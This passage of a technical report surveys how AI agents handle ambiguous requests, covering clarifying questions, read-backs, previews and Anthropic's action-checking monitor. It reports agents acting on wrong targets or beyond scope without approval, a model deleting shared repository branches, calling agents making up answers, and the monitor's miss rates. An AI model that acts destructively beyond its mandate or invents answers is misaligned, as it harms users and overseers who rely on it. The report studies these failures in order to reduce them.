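AM-Bench shows which gaps in a request stop work and which lead agents to break rules. UnderSpecBench looks more closely at the actions agents take on the wrong targets. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built it from 69 kinds of software operations task, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour.

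The researchers kept the environment and the correct action fixed and varied the instruction in three ways:

- Intent: four levels, from a fully specified action to vague wording.
- Target: four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- Potential damage: two levels, from a contained system to a shared or live one.

This gives 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in total. The agents could act without approval, and software compared the system before and after each run. A wrong target means the agent acted on an object other than the intended one. Over-scope means it did more than necessary, for example by using too broad a command. A run can count as both.

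| Harness and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Over-scope | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 1.7% |

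DeepSeek V4 acted far more often than the other models, so it had the most safe successes but also the most runs with a wrong target or excess scope. A benchmark that counted only finished tasks would have made it look like the best choice.

The paper's abstract states that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one of these boundaries, but that range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%.

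An unclear target did more harm than a vaguely worded intent. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe success fell from 67.9% with a uniquely named target to 8.6% with the vaguest description, and wrong targets rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. As the intent became vaguer, safe success fell only from 50.9% to 29.4%. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent can often work out a vaguely worded action if it knows the object, but has to guess when several objects fit the description.

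The UnderSpecBench figures above can be reconciled with AM-Bench, where unclear goals reduced success more than unclear context did. Some of AM-Bench's instructions had no goal at all, and the usual result was unfinished work. The UnderSpecBench figures exclude runs in which the agent did nothing, so they measure only the quality of the actions it took. For a booking service, a wrong action is worse than an unfinished one. The flight request is the more dangerous kind because its operation is clear but its target is not.

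### Weak response to possible damage

The agents in UnderSpecBench were hardly more cautious when a mistake could affect a shared or live system. They acted in 64.0% of runs when the instruction described such a system and 65.5% when it described a contained one, and the quality of their actions barely changed. The two descriptions differed only in wording, so a stronger warning might have had more effect, but a service shouldn't count on an agent to become cautious by itself.

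The type of system mattered much more. For tasks that changed a single object, such as a file or a branch, over-scope rates ranged from 14.4% to 37.6%. The rates reached 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, where a change to a shared control system can affect much more than the named target. The 77.2% figure is less certain because Ji and colleagues say that group has three kinds of task but list seven. They recommend keeping a person involved in changes to shared control systems.

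An airline could face the same problem with a customer's profile. If a user asks for a vegetarian meal on one flight and the agent changes the meal preference in the profile, every later booking will change too. The receiver's list should therefore include the action's other effects as well as the values it needs.

Agents asked more questions when the target was less clear, but they didn't consistently ask more when the intent was vaguer or the possible damage was greater. An unclear target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of three branches to delete. Danger alone doesn't reveal a missing detail, so it may not prompt a question.

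The harness again affected how often agents asked the user a question. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a more obvious way to ask, but they did not test this separately.

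## Deciding whether to ask, and whom

Once the service agent notices that "New York" could mean three airports, it can guess, look for more information or ask. Asking is not always the best choice, because it takes time and the answer may be wrong.

### When a question is worth its cost

A question is worth asking when the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

```text
expected loss if the agent acts now
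  − expected loss if it acts on the answer
  > cost of the question
```

The expected loss is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states the same rule in words and lists three drawbacks of asking: it interrupts the user, it delays the work, and too many questions make the user trust the agent less.

Suppose the airline estimates from past bookings that there is a 60% chance the user means JFK, with 25% for Newark and 15% for LaGuardia. Fixing a wrong booking costs $200, and each question costs $5.

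| What the service agent does | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses JFK and buys the ticket | 0.40 × $200 | $80 |
| Asks someone who is right 90% of the time | $5 + 0.10 × $200 | $25 |
| Asks a calling agent that merely guesses JFK | $5 + 0.40 × $200 | $85 |
| Guesses JFK and holds a seat it can release for $2 | 0.40 × $2 | $0.80 |

Asking a well-informed person saves $55, but asking a calling agent that guesses costs $5 more than not asking, because the chance of a mistake stays at 40%. At these prices, asking saves money only if the answerer is right more than 62.5% of the time.

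The cost of a mistake matters just as much. Even with the 90% answerer, asking beats guessing only when a mistake costs more than about $17, so a seat the agent can release for $2 is not worth asking about. But the $0.80 figure assumes that the reply names the airport and that someone notices the mistake before the hold becomes a purchase.

An airline will rarely know these probabilities exactly, but rough estimates may be enough. In this example, asking the 90% answerer is better than guessing unless the chance of JFK is above 87.5%.

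The rule works less well for "nothing too expensive", because the user may have no price limit in mind. Holter and colleagues point out that such a description has no correct reading to check a clarification against, and that a phrase may be clear to one user and ambiguous to another. The service agent could show a cheap fare with a layover and a more expensive nonstop and ask which the user prefers, instead of asking for a maximum price.

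### Why the answerer matters

A chatbot asks its clarifying questions of the person who made the request, but a natural language endpoint asks the calling agent, which can answer even if it doesn't know what the user wants. A model that adds Apple to a watchlist when the user has not named a company could also answer "JFK" when asked for an airport the user has not named.

The service agent can't tell from that answer whether the user chose JFK, always flies there, or has never mentioned an airport. An invented answer also hides the original gap, because the record contains a question and a clear reply, so nobody has a reason to check.

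Still, the calling agent is the right one to ask about some things. It can supply the origin without interrupting the user, who made the request in Los Angeles. It can probably supply the date too, since it may have access to details of the meeting in Manhattan on 16 December. But it should ask the user about preferences, such as whether Newark or a non-refundable fare is acceptable, unless it already has a record of them.

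A service agent can make a calling agent's guesses easier to spot by asking for the basis of each answer, such as the user's words, a stored record or an assumption. It can also offer "not known" as an answer. The calling agent could still label a guess as the user's choice, so the service agent shouldn't treat the label as proof.

### How A2A carries a question back

In A2A, a service agent that needs more information moves the task into the "input required" state and sends its question to the calling agent. The calling agent replies, and work continues on the same task. EMQX's *Send Follow-Up Turns Using Task.context_id and Resume Interrupted Tasks*, a guide for developers, describes a flow in which the calling agent prompts the user before resuming the task.

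Whether that happens depends on the calling agent's software. According to *Advanced*, part of the documentation for the agent framework AG2, when the question arrives, the client runs a function that the developer has supplied and sends back whatever text it returns. The sample function waits for someone to type a reply, but a developer could just as well write one that asks a model.

AG2 also leaves the service's question out of the final response text. This makes the answer tidier, but if a model replied to the question, the user may never learn that there was one.

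An agent may not have a user to ask. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows a client to act for another system as well as for a person. For example, a travel agency's agent that calls an airline might have to send the question back to the user's own assistant, which would then have to decide whether to interrupt the user.

### How MCP carries a question back

MCP calls a question to the user an elicitation. The way it travels changed in July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* explains that a server used to open its own request to the client while it was still handling the original call. Under the current specification, the server ends the first exchange and waits for a new call:

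1. The client sends a tool call, such as a booking with "New York" as the destination.
2. The server returns a result of type "input_required", which contains its questions.
3. The client gathers the answers and sends the call again with the answers attached.
4. The server makes the booking, or asks again if something is still missing.

The server can include a block of data that the client must return unchanged, so it doesn't have to store the half-finished booking. A question about the airport could look like this:

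```json
{
  "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "form",
    "message": "Which New York airport does the traveller want?",
    "requestedSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "dest_code": {
          "type": "string",
          "oneOf": [
            { "const": "JFK", "title": "John F. Kennedy" },
            { "const": "EWR", "title": "Newark" },
            { "const": "LGA", "title": "LaGuardia" },
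            { "const": "ANY", "title": "Any of these" },
            { "const": "UNKNOWN", "title": "The traveller has not said" }
          ]
        }
      },
      "required": ["dest_code"]
    }
  }
}
```

The last option gives a calling agent an alternative to making up an airport.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the client to show which server is asking, let the user review and change the answers before sending them, and offer a way to decline. The action in the reply is "accept" if the user submitted the form, "decline" if the user refused, or "cancel" if the user closed the form without choosing. A server that needs the user's own answer should use elicitation rather than sampling, a separate type of request that puts a question to the client's model.

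The server can't verify that the client followed these rules. The protocol leaves the design of the interaction to the client, and Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) says the client gathers information "from the user or other sources". An "accept" reply contains the values but has no standard field for who supplied them. Model Context Protocol's *input_required*, a guide for server developers, advises treating these replies as untrusted. The server may also never receive a reply, and it must not send an elicitation to a client that has not declared support for it.

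The specification recommends that clients fill in any default value the server provides. If the airport field already contains JFK, a hurried user may submit it without reading, and the airline would then be relying on its own guess. The airline should therefore leave the field empty.

The form above passes through the client. MCP also has a URL mode, in which the user opens a page on the service's own site and answers there. Servers must use URL mode for passwords and payment details. The airline then has better reason to believe that a person answered, although an agent that controls the browser could still fill in the page. URL mode takes the user more effort, so it is a poor way to ask about a seat that costs $2 to release.

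### Cisco's test of a protocol step

A protocol can also require the receiver to check a request for gaps before acting. Fleming and colleagues, who work at Cisco, compared this approach with two simpler ones:

- **Guess:** the model answers at once and can't ask anything.
- **Free clarification:** the model decides whether to ask a question in its own words.
- **Protocol step:** the model marks each field as grounded, ambiguous or missing, and the protocol sends one query for each field that is still open.

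Only the protocol step had a schema with the possible values. The researchers used general knowledge questions from AmbigNQ, of which 1,172 were ambiguous and 830 were not. They also used 330 flight requests from a collection of customer service dialogues, and 57 counted as ambiguous because the choice among eight airlines was still open. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, since superseded, and Gemma 4, which is much weaker. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

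| Dataset and model | Requests | Guess | Free clarification | Protocol step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ, Sonnet | Ambiguous | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| AmbigNQ, Sonnet | Unambiguous | 69% | 73% | 69% |
| AmbigNQ, Gemma | Ambiguous | 25% | 28% | 38% |
| AmbigNQ, Gemma | Unambiguous | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Flights, Sonnet | Ambiguous | 0% | 67% | 72% |
| Flights, Sonnet | Unambiguous | 23% | 33% | 66% |
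| Flights, Gemma | Ambiguous | 16% | 75% | 88% |
| Flights, Gemma | Unambiguous | 29% | 52% | 86% |

The protocol step's largest gains are over guessing on ambiguous flight requests, where guessing was unlikely to succeed because the user had not settled on one of the eight airlines. Free clarification is a fairer comparison. With Sonnet, the protocol step scored 5 points higher than free clarification on those requests, a difference of about three of the 57. It also needed only one model call per flight request, compared with about three for free clarification.

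On AmbigNQ, free clarification did worse mainly because the models rarely asked. Sonnet averaged 1.10 calls per ambiguous question, so it asked for clarification on at most one in ten.

Fleming and colleagues then removed the list of possible values from the protocol step and ran Sonnet again, using 300 of the AmbigNQ questions:

| Ambiguous requests | Guess | Protocol step with schema | Protocol step without schema |
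|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 33% | 51% | 35% |
| Flights | 0% | 72% | 72% |

The schema mattered for open questions but not for the flight fields, because a missing airline is easy to notice even without knowing the options. Without the schema, the protocol step made a second call on every AmbigNQ question, even the unambiguous ones, and still did hardly better than guessing. An extra exchange therefore helps little if the clarifying question doesn't address the ambiguity.

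The test may overstate how much a schema would help with open questions. Given the list, the protocol step made exactly two calls on ambiguous questions and one on clear ones, even with Gemma. This suggests that the list itself revealed which questions had several readings. An airline can provide such a list for "New York", because it knows its airports, but not for every sentence a user might write.

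The program that answered the questions was always correct, which is the most favourable case for asking. A calling agent that guessed, like the one that guesses JFK, would have removed the benefit of asking. Fleming and colleagues also ran each test only once and did not check whether the differences could be due to chance.

### How often models ask, and what they gain

Pu and colleagues tested whether agents ask when they lack information they need. They took tasks from three existing benchmarks, deleted one or two pieces of information from each and ran agents on the altered tasks. They then sorted the 285 altered tasks by whether agents always failed, sometimes succeeded or reliably worked out what was missing. A model playing the user had the deleted information and answered only questions about it.

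The table shows results for 100 tool-calling tasks. A task counts as successful if at least one of three attempts succeeded. All five models have since been superseded.

| Model | Attempts with a question | Success without a way to ask | Success with a way to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
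| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |

A service should expect smaller gains from ordinary requests. The researchers chose tasks that leading models could complete with full instructions, and in half of the altered versions, agents always failed without the missing information.

On software repair tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and its success rate did not improve, but it had already succeeded in 79% of tasks without asking. As in AM-Bench and UnderSpecBench, readiness to ask varied greatly between set-ups.

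A sentence in the instructions could also change it. In one version, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer. In another, they told it that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The gain here is the increase in the average share of a task's checks that the agent passed.

| Instruction about the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain from asking |
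|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No added instruction | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Busy but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The first 124 questions achieved most of the gain, while the last 80 added only 2.3 points. A developer can therefore ask considerably fewer questions and keep most of the gain, but the executive version cut too many if a failed task is much worse than an interruption.

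Some of the questions were also poorly written. A model that reviewed them flagged problems in 97% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked questions, and in 45% for Gemini 3 Flash. The most common problem was asking several things at once. An MCP form partly avoids this because it can have separate required fields for the airport and the date.

Vague wording could be harder for agents to handle than a missing detail. When researchers replaced information with phrases like "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the information entirely sometimes prompted them to ask. "Nothing too expensive" carries the same risk, because it looks like an instruction the agent can follow. More selective asking seems possible. *Ask or Assume*, a study of coding agents published in March 2026, reports that its multi-agent system asked little on simple tasks and more on complex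 ones.

### When to ask

An answer is worth less once the agent has acted on the wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit:

```text
value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of actions already committed to an assumption)
```

To measure the effect, they took 84 of the altered tasks from Pu and colleagues and supplied the missing information at fixed points, whether or not the agent had requested it. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on some tasks, DeepSeek V3.2, all now superseded. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Goal" means the instructions didn't specify what to produce, and "input" means they didn't specify which data or file to use.

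| When the information arrived | Tool tasks, goal | Tool tasks, input | Coding, goal | Coding, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
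| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

In the tool tasks, information about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through. This result comes from 18 combinations of task and model, so the drop from 0.78 to 0.50 is a difference of five combinations.

According to the paper's abstract, agents that receive information after the midpoint do worse than agents that never ask. The coding results contradict this. Even after 90% of the work was done, receiving information about goals raised success from 0.46 to 0.71, and receiving information about inputs raised it from 0.63 to 0.75. Late answers probably helped in the coding tasks because an agent can still rewrite code, whereas the tool tasks were short and left little time to recover.

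In another 300 sessions of simulated office work, the models could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time, but the evidence for that is weak because early information about the goal helped no more than late information on the office tasks.

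When booking a flight, the service agent can search flights to all three airports on both Tuesdays before asking, because the user isn't committed to anything until the purchase. The results might make the question unnecessary, for instance if only one airport has seats.

### Choosing which question to ask

If several fields are open, the agent has to choose what to ask first. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, do this by working with the possible typed calls. Their system gives each possible value of an open field the same probability, and then scores a question by how much the answer would improve the chance of picking the right call:

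```text
score = expected chance of the right call after the answer
        − chance of the right call now
        − 0.5 × number of earlier questions about the same fields
```

With three airports and two dates there are six possible calls, so the agent has a one in six chance of picking the right one. Learning the airport would raise this to one in two, a score of 1/3, while learning the date would raise it only to one in three, a score of 1/6. The agent would ask about the airport first, although a single question covering both would score 5/6. It stops asking when the best score falls below a tenth of the probability of the most likely call.

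Suri and colleagues tested the method on their own benchmark, ClarifyBench, which has roughly 200 each of clear, ambiguous and impossible requests. The requests cover travel, stock trading, vehicle control, documents and files. A model simulates the user. The table shows the results on ambiguous requests with GPT-4o, which is several generations old.

| Method | Correct tool calls | Questions per task |
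|---|---|---|
| A tool for asking questions | 42.9% | 2.68 |
| The same, with schema details in the prompt | 55.7% | 2.56 |
| Scored questions | 59.7% | 1.39 |

Putting the schema in the prompt produced most of the improvement in accuracy. Scoring the questions added 4 points and nearly halved the number asked. The system still asked 1.08 questions per task when the request was clear.

The formula leaves out factors that matter for a booking service. It treats all wrong calls as equally bad, so it would lead to the same question before a $2 hold as before a non-refundable purchase. It also applies no penalty to the first question about a field and assumes that the answer will be right. An airline could fix this by multiplying the improvement by the cost of a mistake, reducing it when the answerer is unreliable, and subtracting a penalty for every question.

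### Asking compared with the alternatives

Most of these studies compare asking with guessing. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, also tested looking for information and taking a step the agent could undo. They saved a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried every available kind of action from each one, letting the agent finish the task as usual after that one step. The agents ran on small Qwen3 models, so the results may not carry over to the best current models.

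The score for each outcome rewarded success and subtracted penalties for interaction and for unauthorised irreversible actions. Of the 18 policies, always committing to an irreversible action scored worst, and always asking scored second worst. Always searching scored close to the best single policy. In these environments, the agent could often find the information it needed without involving the user.

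That may also explain why a version of Suri and colleagues' rule scored below the best single policy in this test. ClarifyBench removes details that only the simulated user can supply, which makes asking more valuable. Liu and colleagues also ran only an adapted version of the decision rule, not the complete system.

They then trained a small model to choose among the four kinds of action for the agent. When the model intervened at 93% of decision points, the agent's overall score fell by 0.071. When it handed back control after choosing the same kind of action three times in a row, it intervened at 23% and the score rose by 0.034. But the agents also took more unauthorised irreversible actions in every case where the researchers reported that figure, so a better average score did not mean the agents were safer. The training data were also noisy. When the researchers repeated the trials,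 the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points.

The airline's agent should therefore check the user's profile and search the available flights before it asks which airport "New York" means. If it still can't tell, it can hold a seat cheaply where the fare allows, and ask the user before it buys anything.

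## Checking the interpretation before acting

After searching, asking questions and perhaps holding a seat, the airline's service agent has settled on one reading of the flight request. It can still check that reading before it buys the ticket. Checking is easier if the reading is written as a typed request that people and software can inspect.

### Separating parsing from execution

pratikpanda (2026), in *How to Build Safe Natural Language-Driven APIs*, a post on Microsoft's developer blog, splits a service into two parts. The parsing part uses a language model to turn the user's words into a typed request and does nothing else. The execution part accepts only typed requests and runs them with ordinary code.

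The model picks the user's intent from a fixed list and extracts values. Code then puts the values into a schema and checks them. If something is missing, the parsing part returns a question. For the flight request, its reply might look like this:

```json
{
  "status": "needs_clarification",
  "missing_fields": ["date"],
  "question": "Should the flight be on 8 December or 15 December?",
  "state": {
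    "intent": "book_flight",
    "entities": {
      "origin_code": "LAX",
      "dest_code": "JFK",
      "date": null,
      "max_price_usd": 400
    }
  }
}
```

The post calls this schema completion, because the exchange ends when the schema is full. As in MCP, the caller sends the "state" block back with its answer. The block also shows how the service has filled the other fields. Here it has chosen JFK and a $400 limit, neither of which the user mentioned. A calling agent that only answers the question about the date will miss both choices.

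The split makes mistakes easier to trace because an engineer can rerun the typed request without the model and see which part went wrong. According to the post, parsing adds about 250 to 300 milliseconds. The post gives no error rates.

However, the split does not make the parsing more accurate. If the model parses "next Tuesday" as 8 December, the execution part will reliably book the 8th. Validation can confirm that a request is well formed, but not that it matches what the user meant. The post adds synonym tables, cross-field rules and confidence gates as further checks.

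### Synonym tables and cross-field rules

The post's example is a shop that recommends products, with a price preference from -1 (cheap) to 1 (expensive). A table in the code converts "cheaper", "affordable" and "budget-friendly" to -0.7, so the same word always produces the same value.

The number is still an interpretation that a developer made in advance. In the post, "cheaper" becomes -0.8 in one example, -0.3 in another and -0.7 in the table, and all three values pass validation. The table also treats "cheaper" and "affordable" as equivalent, although "cheaper" compares a product with another product and "affordable" compares it with the user's budget.

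The flight request could go wrong in a worse way if the model extracts "expensive" from "nothing too expensive", because the table converts that word to 0.7 and the code will then favour costly flights. The post has no data on how often the table's values match what users want.

Cross-field rules check for conflicting values. In the post, a price preference below -0.5 and a quality preference above 0.5 together trigger a question about which matters more. Whether "cheaper" can trigger this rule depends on the value the table gives it, since -0.7 is below the threshold and -0.3 is not. An airline could use such rules to reject a return date before the departure date, or a flight that lands after the user's meeting starts. But 8 and 15 December both come before the meeting on the 16th, so these rules would accept either date.

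### How much a confidence score helps

With a confidence gate, the parsing model scores its confidence in its interpretation, and the code blocks any request that scores below a threshold. In the post's example, a request for items similar to "the bag" scores 0.55, and the service asks which bag the user means. According to the post, this rule eliminates a class of silent misinterpretations.

A confidence score used to decide whether to act on a reading should be calibrated, so that about 90% of the readings scored 0.9 are right. It should also rank wrong readings below right ones, or no threshold will separate them.

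The confidence scores that models output as text are often far too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded only 22% of the time. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that these scores also vary with the wording of the prompt that asks for them, though less in larger models. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools for gathering evidence make agents overconfident because the evidence is noisy. A flight search could therefore make the service agent more confident in its interpretation without showing which Tuesday the user meant.

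A single score also mixes up two problems, a hard task and an unclear request. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents score the two separately and ask for clarification when the request score reached 0.5. Half the test tasks lacked information such as a product's colour. On the shopping tasks, all five models were more accurate at deciding when to ask with two scores than with one.

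The results were still uneven. GPT-5.1 asked in only about 10% of the unclear shopping tasks, and lowering the threshold to 0.25 raised this to about 12%. For DeepSeek V3.2, a threshold of 0.75 worked best on simulated household tasks and worst on shopping. An airline would therefore have to tune its threshold on its own requests, and probably retune it whenever it changed models.

The probabilities a model assigns to its own output are a better basis for a gate, although many commercial services don't provide them. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested several scores based on these probabilities on eight small open-weight models. The best of the standard scores adds up the model's uncertainty over every token in the call. Given one right and one wrong call, the right one had the lower uncertainty about 76% of the time, compared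 with 50% for guessing.

Ye and colleagues used a version of this score that counts only the tokens that carry meaning, and blocked the 30% of calls with the most uncertainty. On tasks that required several calls and a choice of functions, accuracy among the remaining calls rose from 79% to 86%. Out of 100 such requests, this would block about 11 of the 21 wrong calls, along with 19 right ones.

Models sometimes call a tool when none of the available tools fits the request. One small model, asked for the area of a triangle, used a body-mass-index calculator. *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared several gates for blocking such calls, each set to block 5% of the calls that were needed. Gates based on uncertainty stopped at most 37% of the inappropriate calls. The T-Lens gate, which also reads the model's internal state for signs that the tool doesn't fit, stopped 52%. It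 requires access to the model's internals, and the test did not cover calls with wrong values, such as the wrong date.

These results show that a gate can reduce wrong calls, but not that it eliminates silent misreadings. A model may not notice that an instruction is ambiguous. *AgentAbstain* (2026) examined five cases in which an instruction contained an ambiguous verb, such as "finalize", which could mean saving a message or sending it. No model pointed out the ambiguity in any of them. In two cases the model happened to choose the safer reading, which the paper calls "safety-by-luck".

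### Reading the interpretation back

In a read-back, the receiver restates its interpretation so that the sender can correct it. In NLIP's directory example, the directory tells an idempotent agent that it has recorded the agent as non-idempotent, and the agent corrects the record.

This works because the agent knows the answer and the restatement makes the mistake obvious. In Ecma International's other example, the agent cannot interpret the directory's question about a feature, so the directory records "False". When the directory reads this back, the agent replies that it is correct. Because the agent had just failed to interpret the question, its approval is not evidence that the record is right.

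The same conditions determine which mistakes a read-back catches in the flight example. Suppose the user meant 15 December and wants a refundable fare.

| What went wrong | What the read-back states | Does the calling agent catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The service agent chose 8 December, and the calling agent knows the user meant the 15th | "Tuesday 8 December" | Yes |
| Both agents think the user meant 8 December | "Tuesday 8 December" | No |
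| The service agent chose 8 December but repeats the user's phrase | "next Tuesday" | No |
| The service agent chose a non-refundable fare | Nothing about refunds | Only if it notices the omission |
| The service agent understood 15 December but later selects the wrong flight | "Tuesday 15 December" | No, because the mistake comes after the read-back |

The second row may be common if both agents run on similar models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Using a model from another company may not help much, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models act as judges, their errors are about as correlated across providers as within one. Neither paper tested how models read requests, but both suggest that agreement between two agents is weaker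 evidence than it seems. The calling agent should compare the read-back with the user's calendar or earlier statements, not just with its own reading of the sentence.

People also miss errors in read-backs. *Did You Mean...?* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2023) used 100 requests to a digital assistant for which a model had generated programs with low confidence. Another model restated each program in English, and three crowdworkers judged whether the restatement matched the request. The system ran the program if at least two of them said it did.

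| Method | Programs run | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| Run only programs above a confidence threshold | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Run programs whose restatement people accepted | 68 | 31 | 37 |
| Turn the accepted restatement into a new program and run that | 68 | 40 | 28 |

The read-back kept nearly all the right programs, whereas the threshold blocked half of them. But people also accepted 37 of the 67 wrong programs. One likely reason is that slightly different programs could sound the same when restated in English. The people checking were crowdworkers who had not made the requests themselves, so users who know what they want might do better.

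Offering people several restatements to choose from did not solve this. In a second test, their choices corrected five wrong programs but replaced four correct programs with wrong ones.

### A good and a bad read-back

A bad read-back for the flight request might be:

```text
I'll book you a reasonably priced flight to New York next Tuesday. Is that right?
```

The user would probably agree, since this only repeats the request. It does not reveal the date, the airport or the price limit. A better one would be:

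```text
Los Angeles (LAX) to New York (JFK), Tuesday 8 December 2026
One adult, economy, one way, no checked bag
$380 in total, including taxes. Not refundable.
```

Assumptions:
- "Next Tuesday" means 8 December, not 15 December.
- "New York" means JFK, not LaGuardia or Newark.
- "Nothing too expensive" means $400 or less.
```

The calling agent can now see that the date is eight days before the meeting in Manhattan. Naming the rejected date also lets an agent without access to the calendar see that there was a choice of dates.

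Ordinary code should write the first three lines from the typed request and the selected fare. If a model writes them, they may describe a different booking from the one the service is about to make. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme list such unfaithful restatements as a limitation of their method. The model still has to list the assumptions, so some may be missing.

If two readings are equally likely, the service can show a result for each, as Saparina and Lapata propose. The user would see a fare for 8 December and one for the 15th, and could pick a date without answering a separate question. The service should state plainly how the results differ, because people often chose the wrong restatement from a list.

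### Previews and dry runs

A read-back restates the request, while a preview reports what the action would do. *Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents* (Gaikwad, 2026) recommends previews for actions with large or irreversible effects. This single-author Internet-Draft contains advice rather than test results.

In its example, an agent sends a request to archive a project, with a header that marks the request as a dry run. The server changes nothing and replies that archiving would close 14 tasks and notify six people, and that the agent could reverse the change. To go ahead, the agent sends the same request without the header.

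An airline's preview could look like this:

```json
{
  "dry_run": true,
  "would_change": {
    "ticket": "LAX to JFK, 2026-12-08, one adult",
    "charge_usd": 380,
    "seat_hold": { "from": "held", "to": "purchased" }
  },
  "reversible": false
}
```

The last field comes from the fare's rules, so it can reveal a problem that wasn't in the request. If the calling agent has a record that the user never buys non-refundable tickets, it can stop here. Otherwise, it at least has a reason to ask. Gaikwad also recommends marking risky operations with fields like this one because models follow written warnings inconsistently.

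A preview can be accurate and still describe the wrong flight, so someone has to compare it with what the user wanted. It can also go out of date if the fare rises before the purchase. The airline could number each preview and reject a purchase that cites that number if the price or flight has changed.

### Checking the action with a second model

Another option is to give a second model the user's original words and the proposed action, and ask it whether they match. Anthropic does this in Claude Code, its coding agent. The company had recorded incidents in which its models went beyond what users intended. In one, a model misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository.

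Claude Code's auto mode has a separate model check actions before they run. This model reviews the conversation and decides "whether the action matches what you asked for", according to documentation quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that if the model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

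gu-log (2026), a blog, reports Anthropic's test results. The check has two stages. The first alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions, and the full check wrongly blocked only 0.4%. But the full check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, compared with 6.6% for the first stage. The miss rate is a rough estimate because it comes from so few cases.

Auto mode mainly checks for destructive actions and actions outside the user's own systems. Booking a flight for the wrong Tuesday is neither, so a similar check could miss it. Catching the error would require comparing each value in the booking with the user's request. The calling agent is usually better placed to do this, because the airline may never see the user's original conversation.

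Such a checker may raise many false alarms. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that about 75% of the errors models reported in their own outputs were not real, compared with about 72% when a different model reviewed the output. The different models labelled more than half of their false reports as critical or major, so these labels are a poor guide to which reports to ignore. Some of the reviews by the same model did not include the original request, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing models.

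The wording of the check also matters. Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated estimates when they told the checking model to look for bugs. For the flight request, this suggests asking the checker to find any value in the typed call that the user's words don't support. It should flag JFK, the date and the $400 limit. The calling agent can then look for evidence for each.

### Settling intent with examples

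People may find it easier to judge a concrete case than a general description. TiCoder, a research system from Microsoft and two universities, applies this idea to programming. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced the method, which works as follows:

1. A model writes several candidate programs and a set of tests. Each test gives an input and an expected output.
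2. The system runs every test on every program.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail.
4. The user decides whether the test is right, and the system discards the programs that disagree.

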